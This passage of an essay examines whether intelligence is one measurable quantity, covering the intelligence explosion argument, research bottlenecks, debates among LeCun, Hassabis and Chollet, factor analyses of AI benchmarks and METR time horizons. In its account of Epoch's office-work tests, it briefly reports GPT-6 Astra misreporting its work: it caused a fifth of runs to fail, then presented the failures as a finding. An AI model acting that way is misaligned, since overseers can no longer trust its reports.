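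Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the second premise. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Turing's machines also had no obvious ability to design anything, so they provide little evidence about whether design ability passes from one generation to the next. These objections are strong, and the example shows at most that the second premise might have held once.

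### Bottlenecks in AI research

Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better measurement of intelligence would not change this arithmetic.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the think tank Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To fit a century into five years, research would have to go twenty times faster. By the same calculation, if a tenth of the work had to proceed at its present pace, the century's progress would take at least ten years.

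*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop in AI research, in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they become better and faster, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. The difference may be how much of the work AI does. As AI takes over more research tasks from people, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the work.

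The speed of research depends heavily on that share. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. A laboratory could have AI write nearly all of its code and still see only modest gains if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

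*Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about two minutes a day searching, the improvement saves them only 0.05 percent of their working time. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter, because Google's next improvement arrives almost no sooner. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars, organised their thoughts and did much of their other work, a 10 percent improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10 percent more productive.

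Benthall argues that the only domains that matter for an intelligence explosion are those that help a system increase its own intelligence. He takes prediction to be one of them and looks for the bottleneck there. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy cannot improve beyond perfect calculation, speed depends on the hardware, and gathering data means dealing with the outside world. Benthall says a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data.

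Benthall concludes that a machine cannot cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code. That may be true of a machine without access to more hardware or data, but AI companies regularly buy computers and collect data, and an AI working for one could help with both. His analysis also shows only that some kinds of improvement have limits, not how far today's systems are from them. His approach is still useful because it replaces a dispute about intelligence with questions about one task.

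*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI research. It points out that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that are holding development back, and that more research output may not lead to better systems. It argues that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Limits on computing power, energy, data and the number of experiments a laboratory can run could all slow the loop. The paper adds that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI-assisted research could speed up progress but stresses that the size of the effect is uncertain.

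Evidence that AI has become better at coding bears on the first of Chalmers's premises and perhaps the third. To test the second, researchers would have to measure how much sooner each new system arrives because of earlier systems' work, and whether that contribution keeps growing.

### What replaces the single number

Several parts of the explosion argument survive without a single scale, but they need different support:

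| Premise | Without a single scale of intelligence |
|---|---|
| AI can become better than people at designing AI | Survives, because it concerns one kind of work |
| Better designers build designers that are better still, by at least the same proportion | Survives as a claim about a measurable skill. Diminishing returns could make it false |
| Other important abilities rise along with design ability | Becomes a separate claim that needs evidence |
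| Intelligence will double, or become infinite, by a certain date | Has no clear meaning unless it names an ability and a unit |

Treating intelligence as a single number supports the third premise. If intelligence is one quantity that includes science, strategy and persuasion, a machine that raises its intelligence automatically gets better at all three. If these are separate abilities, defenders of the argument have to show either that they are correlated with skill at designing AI or that a good designer could build systems that have them. They also have to show that slow steps such as experiments won't hold the important abilities back.

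Some of the forecasts don't require much precision. MIRI imagines a merchant in Sumer, 5,000 years ago, who notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. He predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No such single quantity exists, and he could not have used it to predict when anyone would invent the steam engine. But he would have been broadly right about the direction, and better informed than neighbours who expected nothing to change.

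The merchant's prediction came true because writing helped with many kinds of knowledge, from law to astronomy. MIRI accepts that the corresponding question about AI is open. If a machine rapidly improved its own programming, its understanding of physics and psychology might improve too, or might lag far behind.

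## Does general intelligence exist?

If one general ability lay behind programming, physics and psychology, a machine that improved that ability would get better at all three. Yann LeCun denies that even people have such an ability. In December 2025, he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected to people using the term to mean human-level intelligence, because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. He called people's belief that their own intelligence is general "simply an illusion".

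His main example was chess. A good player has to search a branching tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory to search much of it, so "we suck at it". He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every possible environment, which Legg and Hutter tried to measure. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He granted that every finite system has to specialise to some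 degree, but he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun responded by calling the disagreement largely semantic. He accepted that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said it is very inefficient at most of them and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

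That last claim rests on a counting argument. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes an earlier version, in which LeCun starts from the million or so nerve fibres that leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to answer yes or no to every pattern. Three fibres give 8 patterns and 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for answering. Ten fibres give 1,024 patterns, and the number of rules is 309 digits long. With a million fibres, the number of patterns has about 301,000 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of patterns. A brain that stored a quadrillion bits could represent only a tiny fraction of these rules.

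LeCun's arithmetic is right, but nothing physical could meet his standard of generality. Even a machine as large as the universe couldn't represent a noticeable share of the rules. Almost all of them are also arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, so a person who can't learn them isn't missing anything useful. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines sets the standard too low, because a home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any computation if it had unlimited memory and someone wrote the right program.

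Chess and the 747 are better evidence for Hassabis, because they show what people achieved with the time and memory they had. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI system's failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. The same reasoning should apply to people, so losing to a chess program does not negate this evidence.

### The no free lunch theorem

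LeCun, his colleagues and others who deny that intelligence can be general often cite the no free lunch theorem. According to the theorem, any two methods for solving problems, such as learning algorithms, do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem.

A small example shows why. Three programs have seen the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next three. They guess one bit at a time and see each answer before the next guess. The alternator expects each bit to differ from the one before, the repeater expects it to be the same, and the third program always guesses 1. The table gives the number of correct guesses for each possible continuation:

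| Next three bits | Alternator | Repeater | Always guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 24** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Averaged over all possible sequences of bits, every program that predicts the next bit is right half the time, because whatever bits have come before, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. No program can therefore be the best predictor of every sequence.

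The result depends on giving every sequence equal weight, and almost all long sequences are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The real world is much more regular. For example, dropped objects fall, and a cup is usually still where someone left it.

Now suppose there are just two kinds of place. In one, each bit differs from the previous bit 90 percent of the time, and in the other, it repeats the previous bit 90 percent of the time. The alternator is right 90 percent of the time in the first place and 10 percent in the second. The repeater has the reverse record. A fourth program counts whether changes or repeats have been more common so far and predicts the more common one. After a few dozen bits, it is right about 90 percent of the time in both places.

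The fourth program is more general than the alternator and the repeater, and its only disadvantage is a short period of learning. It would still score half over all possible sequences, so the theorem holds. But being bad at noise doesn't hurt a program that spends its time in these two places. In the same way, a machine could outperform people at everything people do without outperforming them on every possible problem. The theorem applies equally to brains and machines, so it can't show which will do better in the world they share.

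### Chollet's octopus

The AI researcher François Chollet drew a much stronger conclusion from the theorem in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He reasons that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, "it can only be understood with respect to a specific problem" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He imagines a human baby's brain inside an octopus. It would probably fail to control the body, and the animal would soon die. Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

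The octopus example shows that a brain needs assumptions that suit its body, but not that a brain suits only one specific problem. The fourth program, for example, suits more than one kind of place. Chollet says our brains specialise in the human condition, but that includes problems as different as farming, surgery and tax law.

Chollet gives a more careful account in his later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution of problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks, and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they wouldn't survive long on the surface of Venus.

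He gives examples of similar limits on the mind. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively helpless in four dimensions. They come close to the best answer when asked for the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

Chollet also draws a more constructive conclusion from the no free lunch theorem. Learning from data requires assumptions about it, so he regards people's inborn assumptions as the source of their ability to learn. Infants, for example, seem to expect objects to hold together and keep existing. These assumptions make people quick learners in a world where objects do hold together, but worse at tasks where objects don't.

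François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks neither has seen before, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

On this account, skill alone doesn't prove intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

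Chollet has since changed his wording. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said of humans that "we have general intelligence", meaning an ability to learn efficiently and adapt to new situations. In a later post, he criticises people who see intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height". He calls it a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and reports that Chollet thinks people are already close to the bound. Machines would still have advantages in speed and memory, but Chollet says people can get most of these from external tools.

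Chollet's conversion ratio is still a single number once someone has fixed the range of tasks, so he mainly disputes that intelligence is "unbounded". Towell objects that human intelligence can be nearly optimal for the problems evolution posed and far from optimal for others. A notebook can store 500 variables, but it doesn't let a person consider them all at once. Towell thinks this limit is why people struggled for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem on which the AI system AlphaFold then made dramatic progress.

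Even if people are close to the limit of learning efficiency, machines could still become much more skilled than people. A student who learned no faster than her classmates but studied for a thousand years would know far more than they did. On Chollet's own account, a machine could be less intelligent than people and still surpass them at a dangerous skill. OpenAI Five suggests, though, that such a machine might lose to an opponent who found gaps in its skill.

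Machines have also improved at learning new tasks. In 2019, Chollet wrote that only humans, and perhaps some other species, could handle entirely new tasks across a wide range. He designed a series of puzzles called ARC to test this ability. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the standard set-up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Puzzle environments cover only a small part of life, but people are clearly no longer the only ones who can learn unfamiliar tasks of this kind.

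### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a co-author, February 2026) proposes replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. The paper defines this as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It measures this ability by how quickly a system learns new skills, but doesn't specify which tasks count as useful.

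They also answer Hassabis, denying that they confuse general with universal intelligence and saying that people have neither. Even if a brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they call "far from an obvious fact", it would have finite memory, time and attention. LeCun had conceded the theoretical point two months earlier.

One reason for the new term is that nobody agrees on what AGI means, and later events support this complaint. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition. Hassabis's demanding definition, reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), requires all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest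 scientists and artists. In January 2026, he said that AI was "nowhere near" meeting it.

Goldfeder and colleagues ask that a definition be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They consider an older definition from Hassabis, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", inconsistent, because it treats human abilities as general when they aren't. They say nobody could assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", without testing an ever-growing list of tasks.

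Their own definition has the same problem, even though it is about learning tasks rather than performing them. To confirm that a system can learn to beat people at any human task, a tester would need much the same list. The tasks would also still need weights. Learning speed is easy to measure for one task, but a system might learn chess in a minute and plumbing in a year, and it has no overall speed until somebody decides how much each task should count.

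Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They combine the no free lunch theorem with the point that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They expect a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry to do each task worse than a specialist in it.

But human tasks are finite in number and related to one another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have a common structure, though tasks can also interfere with each other. They add that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Its owner could still use it as a single machine that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry. The reply to Kelly, who also denies that human minds are general-purpose, applies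 here too, since a machine that loses to AlphaFold could still be far better than any biochemist.

### Three different denials

"There is no such thing as general intelligence" can mean at least three things:

| What someone might deny | LeCun | Chollet in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Some mind is good at every possible task | Denies it | Denies it |
| Human ability is a single faculty | Denies it | Describes many abilities, with a general factor at the top |
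| Machines could match humans across the board | Accepts it | Accepts it as possible |

LeCun's counting argument is about all possible tasks. He and his co-authors also describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities. But in slides for a talk on his research programme, he wrote that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence includes the same goal.

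It does allow a system to master human tasks without being good at all of them at once. A system that became a superb lawyer might have to give up being a superb chemist. This matters less for software than for people, because a company could train one copy of the system as a lawyer and another as a chemist.

LeCun also accepts some ranking of minds. In the earlier remarks that *Human ≠ AGI* quotes, he says that AGI doesn't exist but that it makes sense to speak of the levels of intelligence of rats, cats, dogs and humans. That sounds much like the ladder Kelly attacks, though LeCun doesn't say how far apart the levels are.

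No mind is good at every possible task, but this makes little difference to arguments about risk. Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't have to be good at everything, and a machine could be dangerous without being able to predict noise. The claim that human ability is not a single faculty matters more, because it leaves open whether a machine that is brilliant at designing AI would also be brilliant at persuasion. But if human ability is a collection of specialised abilities, that collection was enough to give people control over other species, so one might be enough for machines too.

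LeCun expects machines to match people across the board. If they never could, many of the worst scenarios would be much less likely. His view that people are specialised can even make such machines more worrying. *Human ≠ AGI* starts from the same premise and concludes that an AGI, which could learn anything that is efficiently learnable, could do things that no human can. If people are as bad at most tasks as LeCun says they are at chess, machines have plenty of room to surpass them.

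LeCun expects progress to take longer than many of his rivals do, but he bases this on doubts about language models. At Davos, according to Kahn, he said that these models succeed because "language is easy", and that they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat another of his arguments, that errors build up as a model generates text. If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an error, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1 percent chance. The calculation assumes that a model can never correct a mistake, but models that check and revise their work can. The argument is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks.

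LeCun's main reason for not fearing a takeover is that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. He has argued that people would remain dominant even if AI became far more capable than they are. This argument depends on what machines would want and whether people could control them, so he would have to defend it even if he were right that general intelligence is an illusion.

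## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

If separate abilities rise and fall together, they can behave like a single quantity, and explosive growth in one would raise the others too. Researchers can check for this in AI systems because testers have run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks).

### From a table to one number

Suppose four models take a coding test and a science test:

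| | Coding | Science | Average | Coding minus science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| Model C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| Model D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

Someone who knew nothing about the models could guess 50, the overall average, for every score. Half of the guesses would miss by 30 points and half by 10, so the average squared error, which statisticians call the variance, would be 500. Someone who knew each model's average could guess that instead. Every guess would then miss by 10 points, and the average squared error would be 100. Knowing the averages removes 400 of the 500, so the averages explain 80 percent of the variance. The remaining 20 percent is in the last column. A and B have the same average, and only the last column shows that A is better at science and B at coding.

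Principal component analysis extends this to larger tables. A researcher rescales the tests so that every test's scores have the same spread, then computes the weighted total that explains the largest possible share of the variance. This total is the first component. The second explains as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Factor analysis, the method behind g in humans, is similar but deals only with the variance the tests have in common.

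The first component's share of the variation rises as the correlations get stronger. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first component explains 77 percent. If they don't correlate at all, it still explains about 20 percent, because any one of the five tests accounts for a fifth of the variation by itself.

### What the studies found

The evidence is heavily against the assumption that each benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the others. Many leaderboards list benchmarks as if this were true, and *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the assumption naive.

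Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first study of this kind in 2023. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most variance, 33 percent. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 66 percent of the variance. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues found that three components explained about 97 percent of the variance. They interpreted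 the first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, as general capability.

Later studies with more models or more tests mostly agree. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one general factor fitted the leaderboard data, with some extra correlations between similar tests. For example, a general-knowledge test and a school arithmetic test correlated more than the factor predicted because both contain mathematics. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that five components explained about 97 percent of the variance across 32 benchmarks, but most of them didn't correspond to any clear topic. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, compared with about half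 for the general factor in people.

Time explains part of this, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 percent of the variance. When he subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, the share fell to 77 percent. So even allowing for age, a model that does unusually well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

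Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. But the last figure comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component would typically explain about 60 percent of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer concedes that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and it is also too small to show that the first one has weakened.

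Once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as further evidence of specialisation, with trade-offs beneath the general factor. But most of the effect comes from the arithmetic of removing a component. In the table of four models, guessing the average always leaves errors of +10 on one test and −10 on the other. With five tests that count about equally, the errors must still roughly cancel, so they correlate at about −0.25 on average whether or not the models face any trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two clusters of skills.

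### One factor need not be one ability

Godfrey Thomson's objection to g applies to these results almost unchanged. If there were a thousand small, independent skills, such as matching brackets or recalling dates, and each test drew on a random 750 of them, any two tests would share about three-quarters of their skills, so their scores would correlate at about 0.75. A factor analysis of ten such tests would produce one general factor with about 75 percent of the variance, the same figure that Haznitrama and colleagues found, even though none of the skills is a general ability.

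The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a related criticism of g in his 2007 essay "g, a Statistical Myth". Whenever all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, the mathematics guarantees a first component to which every test contributes positively. Finding one therefore provides no evidence beyond the correlations themselves, which could have many causes.

One likely reason the abilities of language models rise together is scale, meaning the computing power and data used in training and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Similarly, larger towns have more dentists, bakeries and bus stops, so a factor analysis of towns would give a strong general factor that mostly reflected population. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity* argues that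 components like this are partly stand-ins for scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores on the first component rose clearly with computing power, while those on the second and third stayed almost flat.

Krakauer points to two more causes. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet and tune them to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Human test scores have no real parallel to this, because the people in a psychologist's sample haven't usually all gone to the same school and practised on the test.

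For some forecasts, it hardly matters why abilities rise together. If larger budgets raise every ability, they should bring broad improvement whether or not a single ability underlies the rest. The cause matters more to the explosion argument, which concerns a machine that improves one skill and uses it to improve itself. The models in these studies improved because people spent more on all their abilities at once, so their scores don't show how improving only a model's programming would affect its grasp of biology.

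Some psychologists explain the correlations between human abilities by mutualism, the idea that abilities help each other grow. Reading builds vocabulary, for example, and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. If programming did something similar for machines, getting better at it would improve their other abilities too, and defenders of an intelligence explosion would not have to assume a single underlying ability. But mutualism, overlapping skills and scale can all produce the same correlations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train a model on one skill and test it on the rest.

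### Epoch's index and Epoch's office work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and picks the values that best fit the known results. This lets Epoch compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The index's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius.

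According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch also computes the index for single fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. So neither model is ahead in every field, even though GPT-6 Astra leads overall.

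People already use the index to judge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a report in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement at 160 as at 130. Epoch's statistical model has equal steps built in, but another model that fitted the scores equally well might stretch the top of the scale and give a different speed-up.

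Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's regular work in October 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

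A month later, Hong (2026) published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. They are like models A and B in the table, which have equal averages but different strengths. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task.

The tasks come from one small organisation and people graded them by hand, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. Another test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most, which is one reasonable way to weight different abilities.

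### Jagged abilities

An AI system has jagged abilities if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look similar. Jagged abilities are compatible with a strong general factor, because the factor reflects only differences between models. If every model failed at reading clock faces, that task would contribute nothing to the factor, even though people would do better at it than any model.

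Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in one study. Besides the factor analysis, they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens them one at a time. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before, so a good player keeps track of where it can still be. The eleven human participants averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version without any record of their earlier moves. The models had a full record, and several still scored close to zero. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, one of GPT-5's scores rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

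People found it hard to remember what they had seen, while the models had trouble using what was in front of them. On the text versions of the three tests, the best models matched or beat people. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse under the conditions that people found harder. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well read pictures better, but the mismatch is a reason not to predict how hard a task will be for a model from how hard it is for people.

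AI systems are also uneven at paid work. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio, with a paid professional's work. When the index was released, the best system did acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, about six times the earlier rate, but still failed on more than four projects in five.

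Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence with such a profile "strange intelligence". They contrast it with "familiar intelligence", which is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it works inside. Unlike people and even octopuses, AI was not shaped by evolution to find food and mates in a physical world, so they expect it to succeed by unfamiliar methods and fail in unfamiliar places.

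Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of programs that label images. Researchers can make such a program badly mislabel a picture by changing it in a way that no person would notice. Critics concluded that the programs had only a superficial grasp of what they were labelling. Later experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

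They also draw a practical conclusion from the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that AI may never go through a stage at which it resembles a normal human. It could be superhuman in many respects while still making childish mistakes, so anyone waiting for the mistakes to stop would get no warning of superintelligence. If intelligence were a line, AI would have to pass through the human level first, and people could watch for that moment.

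Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a single scale of intelligence loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Among today's language models the correlations are strong, so one number ranks the models against each other fairly well, apart from close contests such as the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The number is a much worse guide to how a model compares with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about that comparison, which is the one superintelligence depends on.

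### Kelly's missing metric

In 2017, Kelly wrote that he could find no measure on which AI's intelligence was growing exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, which is based on the length of software tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

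A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model is usually several times faster than a person at tasks it can do. The success rate is an average, and a model's abilities can be uneven even within software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

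The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new set of harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

Individual horizons are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in the human times. Some errors in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. For example, if all the human times were twice as long, every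 horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

Kelly's statement was fair when he made it but is now out of date for software. He could still reply that the result depends on the unit, since on a logarithmic scale each doubling is just one more step, like the levels Kurzweil described to him. But hours of skilled work, unlike most scores on intelligence tests, matter to anyone who would otherwise have to pay for them.

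Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original paper says that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, but at very different levels. On this evidence, abilities do rise together, but some started far behind and may stay behind for years.

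Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, and have done so most successfully in coding and mathematics. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

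Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own research. He converts models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons at which a model should succeed 80 percent of the time. The results are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the difference doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam is criticizing the use of a benchmark to forecast performance on real research, and a factor of 33 is a large error in such a forecast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, though, that factor equals about a year and a half of progress.

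## Did anyone claim that intelligence has no limit?

A few people did, mostly on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Kelly and Davis attribute the belief to people who worry about superintelligence today, but "no limit" can mean at least four things:

1. Infinity: intelligence will actually become infinite, perhaps by a particular date.
2. No ceiling: intelligence is always finite but can always grow further, just as there is no largest whole number.
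3. A high ceiling: intelligence has a limit, but it is far above the cleverest human.
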